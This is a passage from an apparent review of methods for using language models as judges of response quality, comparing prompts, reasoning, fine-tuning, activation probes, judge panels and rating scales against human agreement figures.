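| Prompt for PaLM 2 L | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
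| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with eight examples | 69.8% | | |

The best prompt beat the short instructions by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. These gains are probably slightly inflated, because each uses the best of ten or eleven scores. Apart from the eight-example prompt, every prompt scored between 75.7% and 78.0% on summaries, so the choice among them mattered less than the step from S to L. Adding eight examples to the detailed instructions mattered more, lowering agreement by 7.6 points.

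Worked examples raised agreement only for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues tried ten random examples for summaries to check whether they had picked a poor one, but the best only matched the score without any example. They suggest that the model already understood the task and that the examples distracted it.

Sampling 16 explanations per pair and averaging the resulting preferences lowered agreement from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%. The loss grew with the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. The sampled explanations were probably worse than the single one the model wrote at temperature 0. At the highest temperature, for example, one explanation attributed a claim to the wrong summary. Averaging was probably not the cause, since 4 and 16 samples gave nearly the same scores.

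Zheng and colleagues found that adding sample judgments to the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent, but its agreement with human raters on MT-Bench stayed about the same. They added three samples, one for each possible verdict (A, B and tie). On 80 pairs of similar answers, the share on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. The longer prompt cost four times as much.

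The examples helped Claude-v1, the least consistent judge, the most, raising its consistency from 23.8% to 63.7%. Renaming the two assistants in its prompt alone raised it to 56.2%. GPT-3.5's consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0% with the examples, but its bias shifted from the first answer to the second. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether the examples changed either judge's agreement with people.

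### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking PaLM 2 L to reason first raised its agreement with human raters on summaries by 1.4 points with the short instructions and 0.6 with the detailed ones. Reasoning should help more when a judge can work out the right answer. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a math question in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in 6 trials when asked to solve the problem before judging, and in 3 when given a solution it had written without seeing the two answers.

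Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, measured the effect of reasoning at several model sizes. Their judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and marked answers to math, science and general questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer to compare against. In one condition a judge could write at most 10 tokens, and in the other it could reason for up to 8,192. The results for Qwen 3 were:

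| Qwen 3 judge | Quick verdict | After reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | +8.5 |
| 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | +1.9 |
| 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | +0.2 |
| 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | −1.5 |
| 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | −1.6 |

Reasoning cut the gap between the smallest and largest model from 21.6 points to 11.6. Llama judges followed a similar pattern, as the 1B model gained 22.4 points and the 8B model lost 3.1. Qwen2.5 did not, since its 7B model gained 9.2 points while its 3B model lost 0.8.

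Whether reasoning helped also depended on the kind of question. On math, 8 of the 13 judges tested with and without reasoning did better with quick verdicts, probably because they only had to compare a number with the reference. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. On one set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen 3 4B from 71.4% to 94.6%.

A computer program determined which of these answers were correct, so the results may not carry over to human preferences. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences directly, using twelve judges and 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Trained annotators had compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Asking the judges for reasons did not consistently improve their agreement with the annotators. When a judge disagreed with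 the annotators, it often gave reasons that supported its own verdict.

### Training a judge

Zheng and colleagues made an early attempt to train a small judge, Vicuna-13B. Before training, it gave the same verdict at most 16.2% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. They trained it on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes to choose one of three labels (A, B or tie), so it no longer had to write a verdict in a set format, and its consistency rose to 65.0%. On 3,000 other Arena votes, it agreed with people 56.8% of the time when ties were included and 85.5% when they were excluded.

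With ties included, the trained model agreed with human raters slightly more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did, but much less often than GPT-4. The gain from training is unknown because Zheng and colleagues did not report the untrained model's agreement. The training and test votes came from the same website and largely the same chatbots, which gave the trained model an advantage over judges that had never seen Arena votes.

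Newer judges are trained to reason before they decide. This training helped the smaller model more in *J1* and among the critique-writing judges in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. But training a model to reason does not always make it a better judge. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the small Phi-4-mini judged 87.6% of answers correctly when allowed to reason, while the version Microsoft had trained for reasoning judged 83.3% correctly. At 14 billion parameters, the reasoning version of Phi-4 beat the ordinary one by 1.1 points. It also ranked first of 16 judges at scoring conversations, while ordinary Phi-4 ranked ninth. However, the reference scores for those conversations came from two much larger language models.

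It is less clear whether trained judges still agree with people on data unlike their training set. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared 50 open models, including six built for judging, on eight sets of response pairs. One of the six, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic, agreed with the human labels more often than any other model, including larger ones, on RewardBench 2 and the adversarial part of LLMBar. On the other six sets, including the ordinary chat preferences in Arena and MT-Bench, the best judge was a general-purpose model with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

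Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained judges themselves. With 256 human labels per benchmark, they used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Average agreement across four judges rose from 55.0% to 72.4%, but unevenly:

| Benchmark | Before training | After LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 43.7% | 88.1% |
| Safety preferences | 66.7% | 75.3% |
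| JudgeBench | 54.7% | 53.7% |

The 44-point gain on LLMBar is misleading, because always choosing the shorter answer already scores 79.9% on these pairs. A judge could therefore have made much of this gain by switching from preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones. Training did not help on JudgeBench, where length barely predicts which response is correct.

Retraining all the weights can make a judge worse. When Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model this way on 3,349 labels, overall agreement on held-out pairs fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. Agreement fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on safety preferences and rose slightly on the rest. They used default settings, so more careful training might have avoided the drop.

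*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a different side effect in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 judge after reinforcement learning on moral arguments, with the model's own judgments as the reward. On pairs where the judge reached a verdict both before and after training, it picked the argument that crowdworkers had rated higher in quality about equally often (82.4% before and 82.2% after). But the share of pairs on which it called a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the arguments changed rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. A score that left out those pairs would not have shown that the judge got worse.

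### Reading internal signals

A judge's verdict is the last step of a long calculation, and information about which answer people prefer can be present earlier without affecting the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried to recover it in the following way:

1. Run the judge on each pair in both orders and record the numbers that each layer of the model produces just before the verdict.
2. Average the recordings from the two orders to cancel position bias.
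3. Use a set of human labels to fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the human choice from these numbers.
4. Use the probe's prediction as the label and ignore the judge's verdict.

The judge itself does not change. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one version of the probe has only 41 adjustable values.

The table gives average agreement with the human labels for 50 judges. The results are from the stronger of two kinds of probe, which reads a compressed version of each layer's values.

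| Benchmark | Single verdict | Both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Helpful and harmless chat | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The first two rows show the most impressive results but are the least relevant to ordinary labeling, because length alone predicts 80% and 96% of those labels. On LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, and the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. So the models contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

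On Arena votes, the probe beat a single verdict by 6.5 points, but 5 of those points came from averaging the verdicts from both response orders, which needs no human labels. On helpful and harmless chat, the probe did worse than averaging. For typical chat data, then, most of the benefit comes from correcting position bias, which a developer can do by running the prompt twice, once in each order.

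Probes also need labels from the kind of data they will score. A probe fitted on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 lowered agreement by 29 points. When Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted probes on other benchmarks and applied them to a new one without further adjustment, the probes beat the judge's verdict on only one of eight benchmarks.

The results were grouped by judge strength, not by parameter count. Agreement among the weakest quarter of judges rose from 50% to 65%, and the gap to the strongest quarter shrank from 17 points to 8, which implies that the strongest quarter improved by about 6 points. Weak judges may have gained more partly because the baseline was a single verdict, which includes all their position bias. Strong judges still had the best probes, so the choice of model still mattered.

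Better labels also produced better policies when the judge's original verdicts were poor. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on LLMBar pairs. It favored the human-preferred answer on 46.3% of 80 test pairs when trained with verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were already good, the probe's labels added only 1 to 3 points.

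### Panels of judges

Combining several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 89% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 96.6% of the time. Laddha and colleagues tested every three-judge panel from their five best judges, but voting added only 0.06 points, so the judges must have made nearly the same mistakes. The five judges with the highest individual scores all came from the Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families, so a more varied panel might have done better. Letting judges debate lowered accuracy in every setup.

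Errors overlap on preferences too. Mikhailov and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which weights the labels A, B and tie equally, so a judge cannot do well by always choosing the most common label.

| Judge or panel | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge | 49.4 |
| Majority of the five best judges | 48.9 |
| Majority of nine judges | 46.5 |
| Majority of all twelve | 45.7 |
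| Average of the five best judges, used singly | 46.4 |

The panel of five did slightly worse than the best judge but better than each of the other four, so a panel is useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Adding weaker judges made the panel worse. The three smallest judges, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored 21.5 to 25.8, partly because 26% to 37% of their verdicts were missing or unreadable.

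Neither experiment compares a panel of small judges from different families with one large judge on human preferences. Laddha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a varied panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge. The panel's three judges included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, whose sizes are unpublished. The advantage may also depend on the large judge being weak at the task, since PRIMEAPE's panels did not beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

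### Rating scales

A labeler can also score each response separately, instead of comparing the two directly, and choose the one with the higher score. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time with either method when ties were excluded. When ties were included, separate scoring agreed with people less often than direct comparison (60% against 66%) because it often gave both responses the same score.

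*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rating scale affects how well models agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items, which ranged from summaries to moral choices, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The table shows each model's intraclass correlation with the students' average rating, which is 1 if the ratings are identical and falls if the model is consistently harsher or more lenient than the students.

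| Judge | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.731 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.696 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, which had the highest agreement when they averaged the six models' ratings (0.853, against 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100). The lead over 0–100 is too small to be reliable with 150 items. The students used the same scales as the models and agreed with each other slightly less on 0–10, which may partly explain the lower agreement there. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, which are the closest to ordinary preference labeling, 0–10 had the highest agreement.

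Changing the rating scale moved a model's score by 0.02 to 0.07, while the best and worst judges differed by about 0.2 on the 0–5 scale. The effect showed no clear pattern by model size. Mistral 7B gained about as much from its best scale as GPT-4o did, although Mistral 7B scored highest on 0–100 and GPT-4o on 0–5.

### Whether small models gain more

Measured in points, most of the larger gains went to small or weak judges.

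| Change | Smaller or weaker judge | Larger or stronger judge | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first, Qwen 3 | +8.5 (0.6B) | −1.6 (14B) | Correct answers |
| Training to write critiques | +13.8 (7B) | +9.4 (32B) | Human preferences |
| Reading internal signals | +15 (weakest quarter) | about +6 (strongest quarter) | Benchmark labels |

Small models tend to gain more from these methods, partly because they have more failures that are easy to fix, such as unreadable verdicts and position bias. For example, when the two responses were swapped, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position again far more often than PaLM 2 L did. A judge that already agrees with people most of the time also has less room to improve.

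The critique-writing judges show how much the second reason can matter. Training removed 35% of the 7B model's disagreements with human labels and 36% of the 32B model's, even though the 32B model gained fewer points. If the human labels are noisy, some of the remaining disagreements are unavoidable, and the 32B model removed a larger share of its avoidable disagreements than the 7B model did.

Changing the prompt doesn't reliably close the gap between small and large models. On average, the 15 ways of eliciting a judgment in *ReIFE* barely changed how agreement varied with model size, although one of them could still work especially well for small models. Lee and colleagues compared prompts only on PaLM 2 L, so PaLM 2 XS might have scored well above 62.7% with a prompt chosen for it.
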